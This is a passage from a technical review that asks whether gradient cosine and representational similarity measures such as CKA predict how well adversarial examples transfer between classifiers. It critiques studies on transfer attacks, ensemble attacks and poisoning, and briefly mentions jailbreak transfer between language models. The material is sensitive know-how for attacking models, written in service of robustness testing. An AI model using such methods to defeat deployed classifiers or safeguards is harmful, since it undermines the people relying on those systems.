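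Their experiments on poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the test input, help separate the effect of alignment from that of complexity. The best sources generally matched the complexity of the target, and for SVMs a source with a more variable loss was an advantage, but alignment still correlated with the error ratio. This suggests that alignment matters independently of complexity, at least for poisoning. In some cases the transferred attack did more damage than the direct one, which the linear formula does not allow.

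Another limit is that gradient alignment cannot be computed for random forests. They have no gradient, so they can only be targets. On the digits, attacks from most source models fooled them easily, even at small budgets. One tree classified a digit by whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed its prediction by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where an attack could change only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

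### Six arrangements of one network

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the strongest claim for gradient alignment, calling the cosine between gradients "an almost perfect predictor" of transfer. The claim rests on six comparisons. The study added autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, to a LeNet trained on MNIST. They were meant to filter out adversarial noise and could be placed at the input, after the first convolutional layer or after the second. The attacker made examples against the network with all three autoencoders and tested them on the six versions with only one or two.

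The table lists each arrangement's gradient cosine with the full arrangement and its transfer rate under three attacks. "Iterative" is a multi-step version of FGSM, and "C&W" is the attack that Carlini and Wagner designed to find small input changes that fool a model.

| Autoencoders in the target | Cosine | FGSM | Iterative | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first layer | 0.190 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
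| After second layer | 0.219 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| After both layers | 0.249 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| At input | 0.648 | 11.7% | 19.3% | 77.5% |
| At input and after first layer | 0.728 | 13.1% | 22.3% | 89.2% |
| At input and after second layer | 0.773 | 13.3% | 23.1% | 95.9% |

The Pearson correlation between cosine and transfer is 0.990 for FGSM and 0.997 for each of the other two attacks. But the arrangements fall into two separate groups, since the three with an autoencoder at the input have high cosines and high transfer, while the other three are low on both. Almost anything that distinguishes the groups will therefore correlate very highly with transfer. A variable that records only whether there is an autoencoder at the input correlates with transfer at 0.99 for all three attacks.

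The cosine adds information within the group that has an autoencoder at the input, where it ranks the three arrangements correctly by transfer for every attack. In the other group, however, the arrangement with the highest cosine has the lowest FGSM transfer. The correct ranking is weak evidence, since chance would produce it one time in six. All the arrangements also contain the same LeNet, so the result is about adding filters to a network and may not hold for networks trained separately.

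### One source at many stages of training

Saving copies of a model as it trains gives many sources with the same architecture but different gradients. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, did this with five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. They trained each source for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and attacked every second saved copy with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, about 13/255. The targets were separate, fully trained networks of the same five architectures, which gives 25 source-target pairs.

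They measured the target's accuracy on the attacked images, so lower accuracy means more transfer, and a cosine that predicts transfer should correlate negatively with that accuracy. The correlation was negative for all 25 pairs, ranging from −0.53 (DenseNet121 to GoogLeNet) to −0.99 (MobileNetV2 to GoogLeNet), with a median of −0.69. For the median pair, a straight-line fit on the cosine would account for a little under half of the variation in accuracy across training.

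Each of these correlations comes from testing one source model at different points in its training against a single target, so it doesn't show whether we could use the cosine to pick the right source from several architectures. Copies of a model saved close together in training are also very similar, so the reported p-values (all below 0.001) are too low.

A change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, could also have driven both gradient similarity and transfer. Both rose sharply when Miller and Vosoughi cut the learning rate by a factor of ten after epoch 30. When they used a learning rate that went up and down in cycles, transfer went up and down with it.

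The cosine was least useful for picking the strongest source, the choice an attacker would most like to get right. The best sources were only partly trained. In a momentum attack, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next, a fully trained ResNet18 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 26.6%, while the best partly trained copy reduced it to 5.6%. But in many cases the cosine stayed about as high later in training as it was at the best point, so someone choosing by cosine could easily have picked a later and much weaker source. Miller and Vosoughi conclude that gradient similarity is not a perfect proxy for transfer.

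The correlations were strongest for MobileNetV2, at −0.95 to −0.99 for all five targets. It was also the source that stopping training early helped least. This is probably because its transfer mostly rose during training and did not fall much afterwards, so a cosine that rose and then levelled off followed it closely.

For most of their attacks, the best stage of training was the same for every target, so an attacker can find that stage by testing on their own models. This consistency also suggests that the cosine mainly reflected how good the source was in general, since a match with a particular target would have favoured different stages for different targets.

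Miller and Vosoughi think curvature explains much of the transfer that the cosine fails to predict. For every source except MobileNetV2, the curvature of the loss reached a local minimum at the best stage for transfer. Their regression predicts accuracy after the attack using the cosine, its square, the curvature and a separate constant for each source. It explained 68% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.68$), but that includes whatever the constants explain on their own, so it does not show how much the cosine contributed.

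### Changing the gradients

The correlations don't show whether alignment itself causes transfer. The best evidence that it does is still the experiment in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* on pairs of LeNets with parallel or perpendicular gradients.

The gap between the study's medians, 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones, is harder to interpret because both figures are for what the study calls "relevant" transfers. Elsewhere, it uses this term for examples on which the two models agree closely enough to escape a detector that looks for disagreement. This is a stricter count than ordinary transfer, so the ordinary transfer rate between the perpendicular pairs may well have been higher than 17%.

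A separate experiment in the study used LeNets trained to have input gradients of various chosen lengths, with eight networks for each length. Attacks succeeded more often on the networks with longer gradients. According to the study, gradient length can confound comparisons of robustness, but the study does not report the lengths for its parallel and perpendicular pairs.

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, worked with larger models and in the opposite direction. They trained a source model, already trained on ImageNet, for one more epoch to reproduce the class probabilities of a second model, which they call the witness. The training did not use the witness's gradients, but the two models' gradients still became more alike. The table shows what changed when a ResNet-50 was trained to match a ResNet-18, and when a large vision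 transformer (ViT-B) was trained to match a small one (ViT-T).

| Measure | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | ViT-B, before | ViT-B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine with witness | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| Same prediction as witness | 80.7% | 82.4% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| Divergence from witness's probabilities | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Length of source's gradient | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.029 |

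The original cosines are about as small as those Liu and colleagues found in 2016. By the linear formula, a transferred attack on the witness should need about 23 times the budget of a direct attack for the ResNets and about 38 times for the transformers. More than doubling the cosine should cut these multiples to about 10 and 16.

After the ResNet-50 copied the ResNet-18, its adversarial examples fooled a ResNet-18 target on 79.8% of images, up from 44.5%. Ma and colleagues counted only images that both models classify correctly and on which direct attacks on both models succeed, so these rates are close to normalised ones.

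It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from alignment. The source's shorter gradient should not matter in itself, because the attacker rescales each step to fit the budget, but it came with a smoother loss. The ResNet-50's largest curvature at clean images fell from 4.16 to 1.25, which should help a multi-step attack avoid peaks that only the source has. The models also agreed more often on clean images, so the experiment could equally support agreement on clean inputs as a predictor.

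The gains on other targets varied with architecture. The same change to the ResNet-50 raised its transfer by 24.4 percentage points on a VGG-19, another convolutional network, but by only 1.6 on a ViT-B. Ma and colleagues report cosines with the witness but not with these other targets, so we don't know whether alignment with the ViT-B also barely changed. If alignment rose while transfer barely did, the case for using alignment to predict transfer would be much weaker.

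### Changing the attack

Attackers can also look for a path along which the models' gradients agree, without changing the models. Li and colleagues found that alignment falls during an attack and designed an attack that slows the fall. It blends the attacked image's activations at a middle layer of the source with the clean image's, and computes the rest of the gradient from the blend. The idea is that the source is usually fooled more badly than the target, so a milder input brings its responses closer to the target's.

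On ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, the new attack kept the source and target gradients better aligned than the ordinary attack, especially after the first 20 steps. By step 100, it fooled the target 4 percentage points more often. The source's class probabilities and pattern of active units also moved closer to the target's, as intended, which is probably how the attack improved alignment.

The gain was much larger on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 as the source and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, average success against 13 targets rose from 22.4% to 57.1%. However, Li and colleagues also added random noise to the clean images in these runs. They measured alignment only for the VGG-19 pairs, and they otherwise used VGG-19 for CIFAR-10. Better alignment may therefore explain only part of this gain.

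An attacker with several source models can measure how well the sources' gradients agree without access to the target. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) based an attack on this idea in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack takes a small step on each source in turn, with every gradient scaled to the same length, and then takes one larger step in the combined direction. They show that this favours points where the sources' gradients have high cosine similarity.

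Their argument for why this helps starts from the peaks of the models' losses. If an adversarial example lies close to a peak of every source, it probably lies close to a peak of the target too. They prove a bound on the average squared distance from the example $x$ to each source's nearest peak $p_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} g_i^\top g_j$$

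Here $g_i$ is the gradient of source $i$ at $x$, and $M$ is a positive constant that depends on the curvature. A larger dot product between the gradients gives a smaller bound. But a squared distance cannot be negative, so the bound can hold only where the dot products add up to zero or less, such as at a point where the sources' gradients cancel. The bound therefore does not justify seeking strong agreement everywhere along the attack, and the case for the method rests more on the experiments.

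Chen and colleagues attacked six source models together at a budget of 16/255 and tested the adversarial examples on 31 target models. Encouraging agreement between the sources raised success on a ViT-B/16 by nearly 30 percentage points over an ordinary momentum attack, and it helped most when the target resembled one of the sources. They also searched for points where the loss is flat, which raised transfer whether or not the target resembled a source. This fits Miller and Vosoughi's finding that alignment and curvature both matter.

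### Why perpendicular gradients do not stop a joint attack

If aligned gradients cause transfer, a defender might train several models with perpendicular gradients and use them together. An example made on one of them would then rarely fool the others. But an attacker who has access to all the models can attack them all at once. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions of two models' gradients, each scaled to length 1, with a cosine of $c$ between them. The attacker steps halfway between them:

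$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{u_1 + u_2}{\|u_1 + u_2\|_2}$$

Under the linear approximation, a perturbation midway between two models' gradient directions raises each model's loss by a fraction $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ of what a direct attack of the same size would achieve, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the gradients. For perpendicular gradients the fraction is about 0.71, so if both models are equally hard to attack, fooling both takes a perturbation only about 1.4 times as large as fooling one. For $k$ such models with mutually perpendicular gradients, the factor is $\sqrt{k}$, which is still less than three for eight models. A joint attack on two models needs a much larger perturbation only if their gradients are nearly opposite.

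Low gradient alignment between two models predicts low transfer from one to the other, but it is a poor guide to how hard it is to find an example that fools both. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* tests its own defence, which switches autoencoders on and off at random. C&W examples made on the undefended LeNet fooled the randomised version only 14.0% of the time. The success rate was 98.4% when the attacker ran the attack on the randomised version itself, so that successive steps met different arrangements of autoencoders. The researchers expected a network of 25 or more layers to have too many arrangements for this to work, but did not test one.

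### Within families, across families and on new pairs

The evidence that gradient cosine predicts transfer is strongest for versions of the same model, such as one network at different stages of training or with different filters added. Even then, choosing a source by its cosine can miss the best one, as it did with the partly trained sources.

Comparisons across architectures are harder because the strength of the source also varies. Miller and Vosoughi also ran the momentum attack between the fully trained networks they had used as targets. Examples made on DenseNet121 cut ResNet18's accuracy to 11.4%, while examples made on ResNet18 left DenseNet121 at 19.6%, even though the cosine between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions. DenseNet121 was the stronger source in general, leaving each of the other four networks with an accuracy between 10.8% and 12.7%. The correlations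 Demontis and colleagues found cover several families of classifier, but only small models with two classes.

None of these studies, which date from 2018 to 2023, fits a rule on some pairs of models and then tests it on others. Miller and Vosoughi's regression comes closest to a usable forecast, but it needs a constant for each architecture. Estimating that constant for a new architecture means running the transfer attacks that the forecast was supposed to replace.

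## Representational similarity as a predictor

Representational similarity measures how alike two models are in the way they arrange many unperturbed images relative to one another, whereas gradient alignment compares how they respond to tiny changes in a single image. Models that group images in the same way may well share adversarial examples too, but this doesn't follow from how attacks work. It is easy to construct two models that have similar representations but share few adversarial examples, or the reverse. Klause and Bunzel's study of 20 image classifiers tests the idea most directly, but its results are hard to interpret.

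### Calculating CKA

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, and this list is the layer's representation of the image. We can't compare two models' lists entry by entry, because the 17th unit in one model has no particular relation to the 17th in the other, and the layers may differ in size. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get round this by first comparing images with each other inside each model. The calculation has four steps:

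1. Run the same $n$ images through both models and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives a matrix $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, with a row for every image and a column for every unit.
2. Subtract each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the images.
3. Within each model, take the dot product of the representations of every pair of images. The results form two $n \times n$ matrices, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, with large positive entries for images that the model represents as similar.
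4. Treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The result is linear CKA, which has two equivalent formulas:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F \, \|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each layer has a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the dot product with a distance-based measure, but it gave similar results in most of their experiments.

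Rotating one model's representation, reordering its units, or multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others generally changes it, even though the next layer can cancel the stretch. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns the activations $X$ into $XA$, and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, the next layer still computes $XA A^{-1}W = XW$.

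Kornblith and colleagues kept CKA sensitive to stretching for two reasons. First, a score that ignored every invertible linear map could not distinguish between representations with at least as many units as there are images. Second, they found that the representations of networks trained from different starting weights vary most along similar directions, so the relative amounts of variation along those directions are informative. These are good reasons for using CKA to find corresponding layers in two networks, which it did well in their tests, but they are weaker for predicting transfer, since an attack on the input depends only on the function that the whole network computes.

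### Choosing layers and inputs

Two models have a CKA score for each pair of layers, one from each model. Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers learn similar representations even when the networks train on different datasets, while later layers do not. Early-layer scores will therefore be high for many pairs of models and of little use in distinguishing those that share adversarial examples from those that don't. Later layers are closer to the decision that an attack has to change.

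Averaging over all pairs of layers avoids having to choose which layers to compare, but makes the score hard to interpret. A network compared with itself would score below 1, because its first layers differ from its last. The average also depends on how many layers of each type the two networks have.

Using too few images also inflates CKA. If two layers each have $p$ units with random, unrelated activations, their CKA on $n$ images is about $p/(n+p)$, which for 1,000 units is 0.5 on 1,000 images and 0.09 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, and an unbiased estimator of the terms in the formula can remove most of it. But scores from studies that used different numbers of images are not directly comparable.

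The choice of images matters even more for predicting transfer. Researchers usually compare representations on ordinary test images. This shows how the models arrange the data but not how they respond to changes that never occur in it, and adversarial perturbations are often such changes.

### Nearest neighbours as an alternative

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the information about which inputs are closest together. For each input, one lists the $k$ inputs with the closest representations in the first model, and then does the same in the second. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, define the score as

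$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all input-and-neighbour pairs in the two models. If every input shares half its neighbours between the models, the score is one third, because the shared half counts once in the union and each model adds its own unshared half. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 text prompts and 100 neighbours, for which two unrelated models would score about 0.005.

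Like CKA, the score doesn't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. It is less sensitive to outliers than CKA, since moving one input far away changes that input's own list and the lists it used to be on, but few others. But it discards all information about distance except the ranking.

The study measured representations 80% of the way through each model because this depth predicted transfer best. That is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but it means the same data helped select the predictor and evaluate it. A forecast for new models would need a layer chosen in advance.

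### A CKA of 1 with no transfer

Suppose every image has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in the data. Models A and B both compute the representation $(x_1, x_2)$. Model A's last layer outputs $x_1$ and model B's outputs $x_2$. Each model predicts the first class if its output is positive and the second if it is negative.

The two representations are identical, so their CKA is 1 on any set of images. On the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so the CKA of the outputs and the nearest-neighbour overlap are also 1. The models make the same prediction on every clean image, including the same mistakes.

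The two outputs nevertheless have orthogonal gradients, $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 1)$ for B. An attack on A with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 moves an image at $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which A misclassifies. B's output is still 0.5, so its prediction does not change, and a larger budget would not change it as long as the attacker follows A's gradient.

The features don't have to be exactly equal. If their correlation is 0.99, the CKA of the outputs is still 0.98 and the gradients are still orthogonal. The models also agree on about 95% of images if the features are jointly normal. In general, a direction in which the data hardly vary has little effect on CKA, even if a model responds to it strongly, but an attacker can move an image in that direction as easily as in any other.

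One remedy is to compare small changes around an image. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) apply CKA to the shifts in a model's activations caused by a set of small perturbations of one image. They call this frame CKA and used it to study the layers of vision transformers. It is closer to comparing Jacobians than ordinary CKA is, but it still depends on the layer. In the example, it would be 1 at the shared representation, where the two models are identical, and would reveal the difference only at the outputs. Even there, one change to $x_1$ and one to $x_2$ would not be enough, because with only two perturbations, two single-unit outputs that both vary always have a CKA of 1.

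### A CKA of 0.10 with complete transfer

Suppose a layer has 100 whitened features, meaning they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. We copy the model, multiply one feature in the copy by 100, and divide the next layer's weights for that feature by 100. The copy computes the same function as the original, so their gradients are identical and every adversarial example that fools one also fools the other.

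To find the CKA, write $D$ for the matrix that stretches the feature, so that $Y = XD$. Whitening makes $X^\top X$ equal to $n$ times the identity matrix, and the factors of $n$ cancel:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\sqrt{100}\,\|D^2\|_F} = \frac{100^2 + 99}{10\sqrt{100^4 + 99}} \approx 0.10$$

After the stretch, the similarity between two images in the copy depends almost entirely on one feature, while in the original it depends on all 100 equally. Nearest-neighbour overlap also falls, because distance along the stretched feature largely determines which images are neighbours in the copy.

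Only a large stretch has this effect. Doubling the feature gives a CKA of 0.96, while multiplying it by 10 gives 0.20. *POUR* (2025) proves that stretching directions unevenly by a small fraction changes CKA by an amount of the same order. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained networks have similar main directions, which suggests that mismatches this extreme are rare between networks of the same architecture.

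*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also points out that when two networks compute the same function through different representations, a perturbation of the input affects both equally, but a perturbation added directly to the activations generally doesn't. If a length-preserving transformation $Q$ relates the two representations and $w$ is the vector of output weights, the most harmful change to one network's activations does only $\cos\theta$ times as much damage in the other, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The CKA between these representations would be 1, because $Q$ preserves lengths and angles, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee that the same change in activations harms both networks.

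### How far CKA follows function in real networks

In trained networks, CKA follows differences in function to some extent. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests whether representations that a similarity measure rates as dissimilar also differ in what a simple classifier can extract from them. On two language tasks, CKA did better than a measure based on canonical correlations, which is less sensitive than CKA to stretching of the representations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports further comparisons, in which no measure was consistently best.

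CKA can also change drastically when a model's function hardly changes. According to the survey, moving the representation of a single input can reduce the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, without making the classes any harder to separate. For 1,000 images and 100 whitened features, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.01 once one image's representation has moved far enough away, even though the other 999 have not moved.

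Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed CKA's sensitivity to outliers and other simple transformations, some of which can occur naturally in machine learning. They also deliberately altered CKA values without changing the models' behaviour much. This is a problem for using CKA in security tests, because a developer could lower a model's score without making the model any safer.

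The size of a CKA score is hard to interpret even when nobody has manipulated it. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching, in which researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another and measure the accuracy of the combination. That accuracy has an obvious meaning, but a CKA of 0.45 can be interpreted only by comparing it with scores that used the same layers and images.

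### Comparing what models ignore

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, designed a measure that changes the inputs. STIR, short for "similarity through inverted representations", measures whether input changes that barely affect one model's representations also barely affect another's.

The method takes an ordinary image and a second image of random pixels, then adjusts the second by gradient descent until the reference model represents the two almost identically, even though they may look nothing alike. It repeats this for many images and runs the originals and their matches through the other model. STIR is the CKA between that model's representations of the originals and its representations of the matches. A high score means that the other model also hardly distinguishes the originals from their matches.

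Nanda and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, using the layer just before the output.

| First and second network | CKA | STIR, first as reference | STIR, second as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 0.967 | 0.562 | 0.605 |
| Robust, robust | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.934 |
| Robust, ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.405 |

CKA is slightly higher for the two ordinary networks than for the two robust ones, while STIR is far lower. The two ordinary networks gave the same prediction on only 35% or 52% of the matched images, depending on which network was the reference. So, as in the $x_1$ and $x_2$ example, real networks can have a CKA close to 1 on ordinary images and still differ greatly on other inputs.

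STIR can change when the two models swap places, so it is better suited than a symmetric score to predicting transfer. For linear models with one output each, it also has an exact connection to gradients. If every input change that leaves one model's output unchanged also leaves the other's unchanged, their gradients must be parallel. In the $x_1$ and $x_2$ example, STIR at the outputs would be close to 0, because matching $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ free to take any value.

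But Nanda and colleagues compared STIR with agreement between models, not with transfer rates, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would predict transfer well. The matched images start from noise and can lie far from the originals, whereas adversarial examples must stay close to theirs. The score also depends heavily on how the matches are chosen. When Nanda and colleagues chose matches that the second model represented as differently as possible, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair of models in the table, including the robust pair.

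### Twenty networks and fourteen attack settings

Klause and Bunzel compared CKA with transfer for 20 convolutional networks from torchvision, a library of ready-made image models. The networks range from small ones, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, to DenseNet201 and RegNet_X_32GF. They ran nine attacks, five of them in both targeted and untargeted versions, for a total of 14 settings.

CKA scores for pairs of networks were fairly close together, ranging from 0.32 to 0.57 with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, both designed for efficiency, were the most similar pair, and VGG11_BN and DenseNet201 were the least similar. Scores for individual pairs of layers varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.99, so averaging them into one score per network pair probably removed most of the variation. Similarity also fell as the difference in layer count grew, so the score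 partly measures similarity in depth.

Klause and Bunzel report the highest similarity for "DataParallel" layers, which they attribute to these layers always coming first and doing the same job in every network. In the software library PyTorch, however, DataParallel is a wrapper that splits a batch of images between processors and returns the output of the whole network. These "first layers" may therefore contain the final class scores, which makes the layer comparison harder to trust.

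To focus on layers at similar depths, they introduced a variant called Diagonal Box Similarity. It averages only the scores near a line through the table of layer scores, running from the two networks' first layers to their last. They tried 19 widths for the band around this line and chose one that kept a wide range of scores, from 0.40 to 0.75. Networks from the same family now looked clearly similar, as they should. But the variant didn't predict transfer noticeably better than ordinary CKA. Its highest correlations were higher, though its average correlation was lower.

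For each source network and each attack, Klause and Bunzel correlated similarity with the success rate across the other 19 networks. They found possible correlations for AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets or RegNets. No attack showed a consistent correlation across all the sources. They also saw no clear pattern among the correlations above 0.8. Some of the highest correlations had AlexNet as the source, but its success rates differed by only 7 percentage points between targets.

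Chance could account for some of these correlations. Twenty sources and 14 settings give 280 correlations for each method, and about 14 of them would pass the usual 5% significance threshold even if similarity had no relation to transfer. Klause and Bunzel also used absolute values, although similarity is useful for predicting transfer only if the sign of the correlation is consistent. A source whose examples transferred worst to the most similar networks would therefore count as much as one whose examples transferred best to them.

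### The decision tree's 90% accuracy

Klause and Bunzel report in their abstract that a decision tree predicted attack success rates with over 90% accuracy for all black-box attacks and for the C&W attacks. Accuracy here means the share of predictions within one percentage point of the measured rate. In the full results, accuracy exceeded 90% only for the targeted versions of these attacks.

| Attacks in the data | Untargeted | Targeted |
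|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 74% | 96% |
| C&W | 71% | 91% |
| All except PGD and FGSM | 33% | 35% |
| PGD and FGSM | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| All | 3.6% | 8.1% |

The high figures are still well above the baseline of always predicting the average. Klause and Bunzel report that the tree beat this baseline by 73 percentage points for targeted black-box attacks and by 74 for targeted C&W. But the tree received layer counts alongside the similarity scores, and these counts could explain most of the improvement by identifying the target model. The paper's plots fit this explanation, since the lower success rates in the test data came from SqueezeNet and AlexNet.

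The random split may have made the task easier still. Twenty networks form 380 ordered pairs, so two C&W attacks give 760 results, a fifth of which is 152. The reported accuracy of 91.45% is 139 out of 152, which suggests that Klause and Bunzel pooled the two attacks before splitting the data. If so, each pair of networks appears twice with the same similarity score and layer counts, and the two attacks have nearly the same average success rate. For most test results, the tree's training data would then include the same pair's result under the other attack.

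Pooling could also explain why no other group of attacks gave similar accuracy, which puzzled Klause and Bunzel. The tree's inputs did not include the attack, so when a group contains attacks with different success rates, the same inputs have different correct answers and no tree can get them all right. Black-box and C&W attacks had success rates unusually close together, with standard deviations of about 3 percentage points. The accuracy may therefore reflect how the researchers grouped the attacks more than where similarity matters.

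Besides keeping whole networks out of training, a fair test would compare the tree with one that uses only layer counts.

### What success may have meant

The success rates themselves have a strange pattern. Klause and Bunzel give these averages for transferred attacks, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% (19) | 75% (12) |
| FGSM | 64% (22) | 83% (7) |
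| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% (6) | 89% (5) |
| C&W, $\ell_0$ version | 92% (3) | 93% (3) |
| C&W, $\ell_2$ version | 93% (3) | 93% (3) |
| DeepFool | 92% (3) | not tested |
| Spatial Transformation | 94% (3) | not tested |
| Square | not tested | 94% (3) |
| Boundary | not tested | 94% (3) |

In this table, PGD and FGSM succeed much more often when targeted, although targeted attacks should succeed less often than untargeted ones. C&W, DeepFool and Boundary transfer better than PGD, which uses its whole perturbation budget. These three attacks search for small changes that only just fool the source model, and Liu and colleagues found that such examples usually transfer badly.

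Both oddities would disappear if the figures were the percentage of images the target still classifies correctly. Untargeted PGD would then be the most damaging attack, leaving 46% of images correctly classified, and the smallest perturbations would do almost no damage. This reading would also explain why RegNet_X_32GF, a large and accurate network, has the highest figure in all 14 settings, while AlexNet has the lowest in eight of them.

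Reading the success figures as accuracy kept is only an inference, because the paper does not define success or state the dataset and perturbation budget. This reading also doesn't fit the direct attacks, for which Klause and Bunzel report an average of 87%, because it would mean that those attacks mostly failed. The ordinary reading, that the figures are attack success rates, doesn't fit the 87% well either, because it would mean that many transferred attacks worked better than direct ones.

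Klause and Bunzel report that attacks transfer more easily to complex networks and more easily from simple ones. Both findings would reverse if the figures measure the accuracy that targets keep under attack. SqueezeNet and MNASNet, which they mention as a pair with high similarity but a low success rate, would then become an example of high similarity and high transfer. The tree's best results would be predictions of each target's accuracy on images that the attack had barely affected.

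### Models with a common history

CKA and transfer rise together in successive versions of the same model. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, studied networks that learn new classes in stages. They made adversarial examples by attacking the network from each earlier stage, then tested them on the final network. In their main comparison with CKA, the networks learned two MNIST digits at a time over five stages. They measured transfer with the normalised transfer rate and counted only images that the final network classified correctly before the attack.

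For one training method, iCaRL, the FGSM success rate rose from 77.4% for examples made on the first-stage network to 94.1% for those made on the fourth. Dividing by the 95.3% success rate of a direct attack gives normalised rates of 0.81 and 0.99. CKA with the final network also rose. Kim and Lee conclude that similarity between stages is one cause of transfer.

Training stage confounds this result because it drives both representational similarity and transfer. A later version has learned more of the same classes and is closer to the final network in almost every respect. The cosine between the networks' parameters also rose with transfer, so the result isn't specific to representations. Each method also has only four earlier stages to compare.

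The test images also changed. Kim and Lee attacked the first-stage network using images of only the two digits it had learned, but used eight digits for the fourth-stage network. If the later digits were easier to attack, measured transfer would rise even if similarity stayed the same. They calculated CKA on the first two digits throughout, so the similarity scores and transfer rates were mostly measured on different sets of images.

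Transfer did not always increase with stage. With AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, examples made on iCaRL's fourth-stage network succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the third. The pattern was even weaker on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that the networks learned over ten stages. For the ER-ACE method, FGSM examples from the first stage succeeded 83.6% of the time, more than those from the ninth (79.3%) or a direct attack (79.5%).

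Kim and Lee point out that similarity can't fully explain transfer. On MNIST, PGD examples transferred from iCaRL's fourth stage to its fifth at a rate of 94.1%, but at only 84.3% in the other direction, even though CKA is the same in both directions. They attribute the difference to the final network's larger gradients and more complex decision boundaries, which is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' argument about gradient size.

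Angell and colleagues found that pairs of language models with high neighbour overlap on harmless prompts consistently shared vulnerabilities, while pairs with low overlap varied in how much they shared. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) reduced shared vulnerability by training models to have lower CKA with another model, although CKA had originally correlated with shared vulnerability positively within model families and negatively across them.

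### Choosing test models by CKA

A change of sign between families would be a serious problem for Cox and Bunzel's plan to choose source models by their CKA with the model under test. They reason that similar models share more adversarial examples, so a tester should include a close match to find the most likely attacks and a distant one to find attacks the close match would miss. They suggest five or more sources may give better coverage.

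Including distant models would be a sensible precaution even if CKA predicted transfer poorly, because a varied set of sources guards against relying on a single weak one. The proposal to estimate risk from CKA by regression, however, requires a stable relationship between similarity and transfer, and Cox and Bunzel present no new experiment to establish one.

Cox and Bunzel's suggested thresholds are also hard to use. They take these values, 0.55 and 0.35, from the ends of the range that Klause and Bunzel measured, about two standard deviations either side of the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, only about four of the 190 pairs of networks would reach the upper threshold, so more than half of the 20 networks would have no close match in the set. Cox and Bunzel advise testers to adjust the thresholds to their own models. They also give thresholds for the diagonal variant, 0.7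 and 0.45, but these come from the same 20 convolutional networks.

A tester who follows the plan has to run the transfer attacks anyway. By recording CKA alongside the transfer rate for every source, the tester can also check the premise that the sources most similar to the target are the most dangerous. For now, measured transfer rates are a better basis than CKA for choosing sources.

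## Agreement on clean inputs as a predictor

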